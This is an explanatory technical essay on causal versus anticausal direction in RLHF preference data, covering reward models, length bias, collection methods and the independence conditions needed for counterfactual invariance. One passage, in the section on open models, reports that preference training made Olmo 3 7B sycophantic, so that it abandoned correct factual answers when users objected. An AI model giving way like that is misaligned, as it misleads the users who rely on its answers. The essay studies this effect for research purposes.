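# Causal and anticausal direction in preference data, and the invariance conditions each implies

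## Preference labels, reward models and the direction of causation

Developers train AI chat assistants partly on recorded preferences. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to these records. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. Developers then train the assistant further so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now often comes from other language models.

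Suppose a preference dataset contains two answers to a question about mortgages, a 400-word answer labeled "chosen" and a 90-word answer labeled "rejected". A reader may have compared the two and picked the longer one, in which case the text came first and the label is an effect of the text. Or someone may have asked a language model for a good answer and then a bad one, and recorded them as "chosen" and "rejected" without anyone comparing them. In that case, the label came first and the text is an effect of the label.

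The finished file may contain nothing that distinguishes these histories, but a designer who wants the score not to depend on length needs to treat them differently. Explaining why requires some background on how a reward model learns from pairs and how causal graphs work.

### From pairs to scores

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two candidate responses and a binary label indicating which response won (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). Below, the text (T) is the prompt together with one response, since the reward model takes these as input. The preference label (L) records which response won or, for a single response, whether it was chosen or rejected.

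Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Raters often give finer judgements, on five- or eight-point scales, but developers usually reduce these to a win or loss before training.

The standard way to turn wins and losses into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, gives the form that reward models use:

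P(T₁ preferred to T₂) = σ(r(T₁) − r(T₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. To fit the model, developers take a language model, usually add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the whole to minimise the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(T_chosen) − r(T_rejected)).

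A pair contributes about 0.13 to this average if the chosen text scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the scores of chosen texts above those of rejected ones.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change the result, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. More generally, many different reward functions can account for the same comparisons. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data may therefore be unable to distinguish a feature that makes responses better from one that merely accompanies better responses.

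### How length gets into the score

Length is the usual example of such a feature. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and the longer response wins 60% of the time in the dataset. The loss is then smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, where d is the longer response's reward minus the shorter one's. This gives d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By fitting the data correctly, the model has learned to give longer responses higher rewards.

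The 60% figure is plausible. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the shorter response won in 40.3% of pairs in a preference pool called Human-155k. The audit is descriptive and, as the paper notes, does not show whether length caused the preferences. Raters may like long answers, or they may like thorough answers, which tend to be long.

Real reward models detect far more than length, but length still finds its way in. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets and measured the correlation between score and length:

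- 0.72 on WebGPT, about 20,000 comparisons labelled by human readers;
- 0.55 on Stack, 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes;
- 0.67 on RLCD, 40,000 pairs in which a model had written one response to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

In the first two datasets, people judged existing texts, whereas in RLCD the label came before the text. The correlation is substantial in all three, so finding one does not show whether the text or the label came first.

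The bias can also favour short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model indifferent to length should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one.

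A nuisance (Z) is a property that the designer does not want the score to depend on. Whether length is a nuisance is a judgement about the application and cannot be determined from the data. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needed, and a designer who treats length as a nuisance has decided to ignore that possibility or to credit the content in some other way.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow stands for a direct causal effect. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) say that A has a causal effect on B if forcing A to take one value rather than another would change the distribution of B. For example, stork numbers and human birth rates are correlated, so a forecaster could use storks to predict births. But releasing more storks would not change the birth rate, so the graph has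 no arrow from storks to births.

An intervention also cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Normally the length of a response depends on how much the writer has to say. If an editor trims every response to exactly 200 words, length no longer depends on that. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow that points into length and leaves the other arrows alone. Selecting only the responses that were already 200 words long deletes no arrows, because their length still carries information about their writers.

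Two variables can be associated even if neither affects the other. Countries that eat more chocolate per head also win more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because greater wealth increases both. Wealth is then a common cause, and the association it creates is called confounding. The association should disappear among equally wealthy countries if wealth fully explains it.

A collider, by contrast, is a variable with two causes, and holding it fixed can create an association between them. For example, the length of an answer may depend on how much the writer knows and how much the writer pads. Even if knowledge and padding are unrelated across writers, they are associated among answers of 400 words, because an answer of that length with little knowledge in it must contain a lot of padding.

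Selection works by the same mechanism, but it happens before the analysis begins. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating are associated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among films at large. Inclusion in the dataset is a collider, and any analysis of the dataset conditions on it.

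These cases combine into one rule. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Any three consecutive variables on a path form one of three patterns. "Holding B fixed" means comparing only examples with the same value of B.

| Pattern | Example | B left free | B held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | reviewer's enthusiasm → detail of the review → "helpful" votes | open | blocked |
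| Fork, A ← B → C | chocolate ← wealth → Nobel prizes | open | blocked |
| Collider, A → B ← C | knowledge → length ← padding | blocked | open |

One blocked pattern blocks the whole path. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are statistically independent, given whatever the analyst is holding fixed. If a path is open, they are normally dependent, though effects along different paths can cancel out in special cases. The collider row omits that holding fixed something the collider causes also opens the path. For example, a reader's complaint that an answer "went on a bit" is an effect of length, so looking only at answers that drew the complaint also links knowledge and padding.

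### Causal and anticausal learning

The simplest graph for the mortgage example has two variables and one arrow, either T → L or L → T. In both cases, the reward model takes in the text and estimates how likely it is to be the chosen one. With T → L, it predicts an effect from its cause, and with L → T, it predicts a cause from its effect.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced the terms "causal learning", for predicting an effect from its cause, and "anticausal learning", for predicting a cause from its effect. Anticausal learning is very common. The paper's example is the recognition of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, and the classifier predicts the intention from the image.

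Independence tests can't determine the direction of causation in a two-variable graph, because text and label are dependent in either direction and there is no third variable to hold fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues discuss extra assumptions that can identify the direction, but the obvious source of information is the history of the dataset.

### Which came first?

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, determine causal direction from how the data were collected. If either the input or the label was clearly generated first, and the other was clearly produced on the basis of it, the earlier variable is the cause.

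Their examples show that the name of a task doesn't determine its causal direction. Intent classification, where a model reads a message and names the writer's purpose, is anticausal if writers state their purpose and then write the message, because the purpose causes the text. It is causal if other people read finished messages and guess at the purpose, because the text then causes the annotation. The direction also varies in question answering. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators received a passage and made up questions to fit it, so the answer came before the question. For the Natural Questions dataset, annotators looked for answers to real search queries, so the question came first.

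The second half of the test is needed because the order of events alone can give the wrong graph. Suppose a team marks every response from the larger of two models as chosen, without reading any of them. The texts exist before the labels, but the team didn't use the texts to produce the labels. The identity of the model is a common cause of both the text and the label.

Jin and colleagues also interpret the arrow in terms of intervention, to mean that changing the cause may change the effect but changing the effect does not change the cause. If a reader picked the 400-word answer, cutting it to 50 words before the reader saw it might have made it lose, but flipping the label in the file afterwards would not change the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data this way, with the texts as treatments given to a labeller and the label as the outcome.

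The RLCD method (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) fits the opposite pattern. It makes two versions of one prompt, one encouraging a quality such as helpfulness and one discouraging it. A language model answers both, and the method automatically labels the answer to the encouraging version as preferred, with no later scoring. Changing the instruction from "helpful" to "unhelpful" changes the text, but editing the finished text doesn't change the label, because the method assigns the label without consulting the text. Length can still correlate with the label even if no reader prefers longer answers, since a model told to be helpful may simply write more. To limit unintended differences in general, Yang and colleagues advise wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, so that the responses differ in little besides the intended quality.

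Direction is therefore a fact about how people collected the data. It is not a property of the model's architecture. Singhal and colleagues built on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama models, with the same Bradley-Terry formula, for data labelled by readers and for RLCD data. Even a single text can serve in both directions. Veitch and colleagues point to online reviews: predicting how many "helpful" votes a review received is causal, because voters react to the text, while predicting the star rating is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion shaped the text. (The phrase "causal language model", which describes the network inside many reward models, is no guide either. It means only that the network processes text from left to right.)

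A preference dataset can mix both causal directions. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), a human expert wrote the accepted answer in 4,899 of 5,386 preference pairs (91.0%), and a model wrote it in the other 487. The label comes before the text when an expert writes an answer to be the accepted one, but after it when an annotator accepts a model's finished response. The reward model receives both kinds of pair in the same format.

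Veitch and colleagues proved that the direction matters for any score that would stay the same whatever value the nuisance took. Such a score must satisfy one independence condition if the label causes the text, and a different one if the text causes the label and selection does not link label and nuisance. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a designer who enforces the wrong one may leave the influence of length in place or discard more useful information than necessary.

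## How preference pairs are produced, and which direction each method implies

To choose between the two conditions, a designer has to find out how each pair was produced. The best evidence is usually the developers' description of how they collected the data.

### Pairs judged after writing

In the most familiar method, a user types a prompt, a model generates two responses, and the user picks one. Often a language model does the judging instead. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data began with 271,000 prompts. A range of strong models answered the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers. The developers recorded the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

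The judge can also be a simple program. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) sampled several solutions to school mathematics problems and recorded a solution with the right final answer as better than one with a wrong answer. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, they computed the label from human ratings of each response, with weights that included 0.8 for correctness, 0.65 for helpfulness and −0.4 for verbosity, so verbosity lowered the score. In all these cases the direction is causal, because the text comes first and the label depends on its content.

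Kobalczyk and van der Schaar view texts as treatments and labels as outcomes, following the potential-outcomes framework that statisticians apply to medical treatments. For every prompt x and pair of responses y and y′, each labeller has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′), which is the label they would give if they saw those texts. Almost all of these outcomes are unobserved. For instance, nobody knows whether the reader who picked the 400-word mortgage answer would have picked a 200-word version of it.

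Three assumptions allow a designer to estimate such outcomes from recorded labels. Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the labeller would give to the texts that they actually saw. Unconfoundedness means that no unobserved factor affects both which texts a labeller sees and which response the labeller would prefer. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under these assumptions,

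E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the average label people would give these texts, and the right side is the average label given by the people who happened to see them. When the two are equal, an association in the data is also a causal effect.

Positivity can't hold literally, because any dataset contains only a tiny share of all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require only that every combination of relevant features can appear, and they tested the effect of making some combinations rare. They took responses already rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and computed each label from a reward that weighted these ratings ¼ and ¾. When the two ratings were uncorrelated in training, the reward model chose correctly in 69.3% of new pairs of the same kind and in 64.5% of pairs where the ratings were negatively correlated. With a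 training correlation of 0.6, the figures were 67.8% and 59.7%. The labels depended on the texts by construction, but the reward model still did not reliably separate the two features. Across all of UltraFeedback, the public dataset they used, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63.

Unconfoundedness is doubtful whenever users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do, so expertise affects both the texts and the labels. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) describes a similar problem for single texts with ratings. People who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful content and to rate it highly.

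Randomly assigning texts to annotators removes this problem, as Lin and colleagues point out, because nothing about the annotator then influences what they read. Crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts this way, whereas people who upvote answers on a website choose which ones to open. The text affects the label in both cases, but in the upvote data the two are also connected through the reader's interests.

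### Labels fixed by an instruction

RLCD, the previous section's example of label-first data, was a response to a weakness of AI judging. AI judging usually samples both responses from the same prompt, and they are often about equally good. In one case that Yang and colleagues print, both responses helped a user smear someone, yet the judge gave a probability of 0.58 that one was better. About 60% of the judge's verdicts were even less decisive. RLCD gives up these close comparisons to get labels that are more often right.

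Yang and colleagues produced harmless and harmful answers by changing the instruction. They inserted a short description in parentheses just before the point where the assistant begins to speak. The two versions might differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, and three for story outlines, covering interest, structure and relevance to the premise.

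The label determines which phrase goes into the generating model's prompt, so anything in the text that the phrase affects will be associated with the label. In a published example, the harmless answer gives its reasons over four sentences, while the harmful one has two sentences and ends with an exclamation mark, although neither prompt asked for a difference in length or punctuation. Careful prompting can prevent some differences. For the outlines, Yang and colleagues ended both prompts with "1." so that both responses would start as numbered lists. But similar prompts don't guarantee similar texts, and the length correlation that Singhal and colleagues found in RLCD data shows that at least one nuisance remained.

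*Self-Taught Evaluators* fixes each response's label by which instruction the response was written to answer. A language model first answers the user's instruction as usual, and this answer becomes the chosen response. The model then writes a modified instruction, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good answer to it. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. For example, if the user asks how to remortgage a house, the rejected response might be an excellent explanation of how to get a first mortgage.

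The label here determines which question the response addresses. Because both responses are attempts at a good answer, fluency and general competence should predict the label less well than if the model had written a deliberately bad answer. Wang and colleagues tried both methods. The evaluator trained on answers to altered questions scored 83.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether judges can pick the better of two responses. The one trained on deliberately bad answers scored 80.7, and the untrained model scored 75.4. This is what one would expect if deliberately bad answers are too easy to recognise, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nuisances such as fluency.

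Other nuisances may remain. The model sees the first answer while writing the second, and has to produce the altered question and its answer together in a strict format. The second answer might therefore avoid phrases from the first or differ from it in length.

Wang and colleagues also filtered their pairs. They were training a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so they needed examples of correct reasoning. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgements and discarded the pair if none agreed with the preset label. These judgements can't change a label, but they can remove a pair from the dataset, so inclusion depends on both text and label, which makes it a collider. The filter would probably remove a pair whose rejected response happened to answer the original question well.

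### Labels fixed by the choice of model

Delta learning produces preference pairs without special instructions. Geng and colleagues gave the same prompts to two models from one family, then recorded every answer from the larger model as chosen and every answer from the smaller as rejected. Their main experiment used the versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the resulting 264,806 pairs improved a third model about as much as training on the Tülu 3 data did (average scores of 63.4 and 63.0, respectively, on 11 benchmarks), even though neither Qwen model was much better than the model being trained.

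The previous section described this arrangement as a common cause, since the identity of the model determines both the text and the label. But with a fixed pair of models, identity and label carry the same information, so we can merge them into one variable with an arrow into the text, which makes the direction anticausal. In the potential-outcomes notation, L(x; y, y′) doesn't vary with the texts, because nobody reads them. All of the association between text and label comes from the assignment of models to roles, so unconfoundedness fails.

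A short calculation shows what a reward model learns from such data. Let p_C(t) be the probability that the larger model writes text t in answer to a given prompt, and p_R(t) the probability that the smaller one does. Suppose the models write independently, and someone hands over two texts, a and b, in random order. The odds that a is the chosen one are

p_C(a) p_R(b) : p_R(a) p_C(b).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r(t) = log(p_C(t)/p_R(t)). Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, identify this log-ratio as the reward that best explains delta-learning labels. It measures how much more likely the larger model was than the smaller one to have written the text. Quality and formatting habits both raise the score only to the extent that they help tell the two models apart. The same calculation holds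 for RLCD, with two instructions in place of the two models.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single habit predicts the label. If the larger model shows some feature in a share p_C of its answers and the smaller in a share p_R, then guessing from that feature alone, with ties broken at random, gives an accuracy of

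½ + ½ |p_C − p_R|.

For example, if the larger model uses bold headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the correlation. The larger model might use more headings than the smaller in mathematics and fewer in coding, so that the gaps cancel overall even though headings still predict the chosen response within each subject.

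Length shows how much depends on the particular models. Curci and colleagues compared several pairs with a judged dataset that drew on many models:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, with an AI judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| Olmo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
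| Olmo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

In Geng and colleagues' data, by contrast, the chosen responses could be shorter. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen responses and the 0.5B version wrote the rejected ones, the chosen responses averaged 777 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected ones 1,318. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, which may partly explain the difference. A designer therefore can't assume that delta learning favours long answers, or that two models with responses of similar length produce pairs free of nuisances. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems, using 11 formatting features and no measure of length. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen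 answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

Curci and colleagues also found that data from a single pair of models helped the models they trained much less than judged data from many models, which conflicts with the parity that Geng and colleagues reported. They attribute this to habits specific to each generator, though they didn't intervene on those habits directly. They also drew responses from nine models in three tiers of ability, always recording the response from the higher tier as chosen. Average results improved for three of the four trained models, but stayed well below those from judged data. The pooled data are still anticausal, since the label determines which tier can supply the response and no judge reads the responses. Pooling weakens habits peculiar to one model but doesn't remove those that stronger models tend to share, such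 as writing longer answers.

### Open models trained on label-first pairs

These methods are used outside experiments. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models whose preference data came largely from delta learning. For the Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, the developers collected pairs for 200,000 prompts, taking the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. They did this partly because a judged dataset needs a varied pool of models, and few models with open reasoning were available.

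The Instruct models, which answer directly, were trained on a mixture that Blank and colleagues report as 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. As in the delta-learning pairs, a stronger and a weaker model wrote the final turns of those conversations, so slightly more than half of the mixture is anticausal. Lecture slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice* report that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, arrived at a similar setup.

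The Olmo 3 developers used these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the pairs without first training a separate reward model. DPO still gives each response an implicit reward, which grows as the trained model becomes more likely to write that response relative to the original model. A nuisance can affect this implicit reward just as it can affect an explicit one.

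For the Think data, the developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and for signs of the generating model's identity, but deliberately left the rejected responses unfiltered. Whatever the filter removes can therefore appear only in rejected responses. A reward learned from these pairs could penalize such content even if the two Qwen models had produced it equally often.

Nuisances in this data may not be visible in any single text. Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B gives way, abandoning a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% before the preference stage to 32% after it. Yet a search of the roughly 260,000 conversations found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly gave way. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels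 reversed gave 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so the likeliest explanation is that the labels rewarded general resemblance to the larger model, including a trait that the prompts never elicited.

### Edited responses and mixed datasets

Some collection methods don't have a single direction. In one, an editor improves a model's answer, and the dataset records the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduces CLAIR, a method of this kind in which an AI does the editing. Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits of weak answers as a future source of pairs.

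The edited version's label came before its text, because the editor wrote it to be the better one. The original is harder to classify. It existed before anyone labelled it, but if every answer goes to the editor, its wording doesn't affect its label. If only answers that a reader found poor go to the editor, the wording does affect the label, and that half of the pair is causal. A final check can change the direction again if a reader compares both versions and may prefer the original, because the label then depends on the texts.

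Edits do have an advantage for someone worried about nuisances. Whatever the editor leaves alone is the same in both responses, so it can't predict the label within the pair. What the editor habitually changes can. An editor who always adds a caveat makes caveats a mark of the chosen response. (A rewrite that changes only the nuisance serves a different purpose, as training data that teaches the reward to ignore it.)

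Mixed datasets are a more common difficulty. Developers create them because combining sources can improve performance. *Olmo 3* reports that a development model averaged 57.6 on benchmarks with delta-learning pairs alone, 57.4 with judged pairs alone, and 60.4 with both. Wang and colleagues combined their synthetic pairs with the human-rated HelpSteer2 data in several proportions, and the best mixture scored only slightly higher than HelpSteer2 alone (85.8 versus 85.6).

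The two kinds of pair can't be told apart afterwards by looking at a nuisance such as length. In the Olmo 3 data, the 80th-percentile difference in length between chosen and rejected responses was 564 tokens for delta-learning pairs and 538 for judged pairs. The developers treated both kinds alike, limiting the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn subsets. A designer who wants to enforce an independence condition therefore needs a record of how each pair was produced.

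This kind of mixing predates preference data. Jin and colleagues observe that translation datasets routinely combine sentences translated from English into Spanish with sentences translated from Spanish into English. The two kinds look alike in the dataset, but researchers have found that models trained on each separately perform differently.

### Could ordinary judged data be anticausal?

In Jin and colleagues' intent-classification example, the direction depended on whether the writer or a later reader supplied the label, and the same is true of preferences. Suppose a tutor writes one explanation meant to be clear and another meant to be confusing. The data are anticausal if the labels come from the tutor's intentions and causal if they come from students who read both and vote, even though the texts, and probably most of the labels, are the same.

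This overlap suggests another reading of judged data, in which the students' vote may be just a noisy measurement of the clarity the tutor intended. On this reading, the intended clarity caused the text and the vote stands in for that clarity, so a model that predicts the vote from the text is predicting a cause from its effect. Predicting a review's star rating is anticausal for similar reasons.

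This view has some merit. Designers want the reward to measure quality, and care about a judge's verdict mainly as evidence of it. Verdicts also often agree with facts that were fixed before the text was written, such as the size of the model that wrote it. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their delta-learning pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. The judged half of the Olmo 3 Instruct data should show a similar pattern, because the developers included weak models in the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Blank and colleagues found that this half fitted the same trend as their delta-learning data. The more sycophantic the models behind the chosen responses were, relative to those behind the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

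The anticausal reading is hard to apply to the most common form of AI judging, in which one model answers the same prompt twice. The writer's intention, ability and instructions are the same for both responses, which differ only because of random sampling, so the label can't be a measurement of any of these. "Chosen" is also a relative term. A response can win against one alternative and lose to another, so no property of its writer could determine the label in advance.

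If someone intervenes by padding a response before the judge sees it, the verdict may change, but the writer's intention doesn't. The recorded label therefore depends on the text, including parts unrelated to intended quality.

Geng and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice. They trained one model on the original delta-learning labels and another on GPT-4o's labels for the same texts. On one set of test prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which they attribute to AI judges' known preference for long responses. Part of the gap may come from the original labels, since the larger model's answers were slightly shorter on average. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that a judge adds only random noise to a quality fixed beforehand.

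The causal reading is therefore the better default for judged data. The anticausal reading would be reasonable if the target existed before the text and the judge recovered it regardless of the nuisance. A designer who suspects that judges reward length cannot make the second assumption.

### Direction by collection method

| Collection method | Order of events | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators compare responses assigned at random | Texts, then verdict | Causal |
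| Users compare answers to their own prompts, or vote on answers that they chose to read | Texts, then verdict; the user's interests affect both | Causal, with possible confounding |
| An AI judge or an answer-checking program compares responses | Texts, then verdict | Causal |
| RLCD | Label and instruction, then text | Anticausal |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Label and choice of question, then text, then a filter | Anticausal, with selection |
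| Delta learning, with two models or a ranked pool | Label and choice of model, then text | Anticausal |
| Delta-learning texts with new labels from a judge | Texts, then verdict | Causal |
| Edited version chosen over the original | Original, then an edit written to be better | Anticausal for the edit; for the original, depends on why it went to the editor |
| Mixture of methods | Varies from pair to pair | Mixed; needs a record for each pair |

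## Deriving the two independence conditions

Veitch and colleagues start from an informal way of testing text classifiers, which is to change something that should not matter and see whether the prediction moves. A tester might swap the name of an actor in a film review, or pad a 90-word answer to 400 words. Their definition turns this test into a requirement. Let T(z) be the text that would have existed if the nuisance had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

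r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

and for all texts, apart from exceptions with probability zero. Equal averages are not enough. If padding raised the scores of half the answers and lowered the scores of the other half by the same amount, the average would stay put, but the reward model would not be invariant.

The requirement also covers whatever else the nuisance changes, because T(z) includes those changes. Cutting a 400-word mortgage answer to 90 words probably removes its worked example. If length determines whether an answer has room for a worked example, a score that is invariant to length can't reward worked examples either.

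A designer who had both versions of every text could penalise any difference between their scores. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to training an assistant in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and used fixed rules to swap the demographic words in the responses, such as "she" for "he". No such rule exists for length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response of length 50 that would have existed instead. Without such pairs, the designer has to rely on consequences of invariance that show up in ordinary data.

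### The text in three parts

The theory deals with one text and one label at a time, so L here records whether a response was chosen or rejected. Veitch and colleagues divide the text according to its causal connections:

- T_core is everything about the text that the nuisance does not affect.
- T_surface is what the nuisance affects but has no causal link to the label.
- T_overlap is what the nuisance affects and also has a causal link to the label.

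For example, a reader might judge an answer about mortgages, with length as the nuisance. The accuracy of the quoted interest rate belongs to the core, and filler that readers skip belongs to the surface. A worked example that readers value but that fits only in a long answer belongs to the overlap.

These parts need not be separate stretches of text, and nobody has to locate them. Veitch and colleagues proved that T_core exists whenever the nuisance takes discrete values, as a word count does, and that a score is invariant exactly when it depends only on T_core. We can therefore find what an invariant score must satisfy by determining when T_core is independent of Z.

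The independence condition depends on the graph. In both graphs, the nuisance Z has arrows into T_surface and T_overlap but not into T_core. The causal graph also has arrows from T_core and T_overlap into the label L, and the anticausal graph reverses these arrows. Z and L may also be associated for a reason outside the text, either because they have a common cause (Z ← U → L) or because both affect whether an example enters the dataset (Z → S ← L, where S records inclusion).

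### If the label came first

In the anticausal graph with a common cause, two paths connect the core to the nuisance:

- T_core ← L ← U → Z
- T_core ← L → T_overlap ← Z

The path through the common cause is open because it contains no collider. The path through the overlap is blocked because T_overlap is a collider and we don't hold it fixed. Holding L fixed blocks the first path and leaves the second blocked. The core is then independent of the nuisance among texts with the same label, so an invariant score must satisfy label-conditional independence, r(T) ⊥ Z | L. Selection on label and nuisance implies the same condition. It creates the path T_core ← L → S ← Z, which is open because the dataset contains only included examples, and holding L fixed blocks that path too.

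A made-up example shows why the label has to be held fixed. Suppose half of all responses are chosen, and 80% of the chosen responses are long, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. Suppose also that 90% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses are accurate, whatever their length. If a reward model gives 1 to accurate responses and 0 to inaccurate ones, its scores don't depend directly on length. Yet its average score is 0.78 for long responses and 0.42 for short ones, because most of the long responses are chosen and most of the short ones are rejected. A designer who mistook this gap for length bias and trained it away would get a model that underweighted accuracy or penalised length.

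### If the text came first

In the causal graph with a common cause, the paths are

- T_core → L ← U → Z
- T_core → L ← T_overlap ← Z

The label is a collider on both paths, so both are blocked unless we condition on the label. An invariant score must therefore satisfy marginal independence, r(T) ⊥ Z. The condition is the same if there is no common cause and readers simply like what long answers contain, in which case only the path through the overlap exists.

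The condition is also the same if the nuisance influences the label directly. Wang and colleagues draw the graph for reward models this way, with an arrow from the nuisance to the human label to represent labelling bias. The label is still a collider on the path T_core → L ← Z, so they also derive marginal independence.

Here holding the label fixed does harm. Suppose accurate and inaccurate responses are equally common at both lengths, and readers choose 90% of accurate long responses, 60% of accurate short ones, 40% of inaccurate long ones and 10% of inaccurate short ones. Accuracy is then independent of length in the dataset as a whole. Among the chosen responses, however, 86% of the short ones are accurate and only 69% of the long ones, because readers rarely choose an inaccurate response unless it is long. Forcing scores to match across lengths within each label would make the model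 close this gap by adding to the scores of long responses, which is the bias the designer wanted to remove.

One might hope to avoid the choice by enforcing both conditions. This fails whenever label and nuisance are associated. If label-conditional independence holds, the distribution of scores at a given value z of the nuisance is

P(r | Z = z) = P(r | L = 1) P(L = 1 | Z = z) + P(r | L = 0) P(L = 0 | Z = z).

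Marginal independence requires this mixture to be the same for every z. Because the mixing weights vary with z, this holds only if P(r | L = 1) = P(r | L = 0), in which case the score would carry no information about which responses were chosen. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, use the same argument to prove that the best invariant predictor in their anticausal setting violates marginal independence whenever label and nuisance are associated.

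### If something filtered the dataset

Suppose now that the text came first, but the label and nuisance are associated because both affected which examples entered the dataset, as in the earlier example of film reviews. Every example in the dataset has S fixed at "included", which opens the path T_core → L → S ← Z. Marginal independence therefore fails for an invariant score, even though the text caused the label.

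Holding L fixed blocks this path, but it also opens T_core → L ← T_overlap ← Z, where the label is a collider. Label-conditional independence returns only if that path doesn't exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore require the association to be "purely spurious", which they define as

L ⊥ T | T_core, Z.

Given the nuisance, only the core of the text carries information about the label. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes such an association between the nuisance and the label as one in which intervening on the nuisance would not affect the label, or vice versa.

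The result can be checked with a line of algebra. Let s(L, Z) be the probability that an example with that label and nuisance enters the dataset. If the nuisance has no effect on the label, then among included examples with a given label

P(T_core, Z | L, included) ∝ [P(T_core) P(L | T_core)] × [P(Z) s(L, Z)].

The left bracket contains no Z and the right one contains no T_core, so T_core and Z are independent. If length affected readers, P(L | T_core) would become P(L | T_core, Z), and the expression would no longer factor this way.

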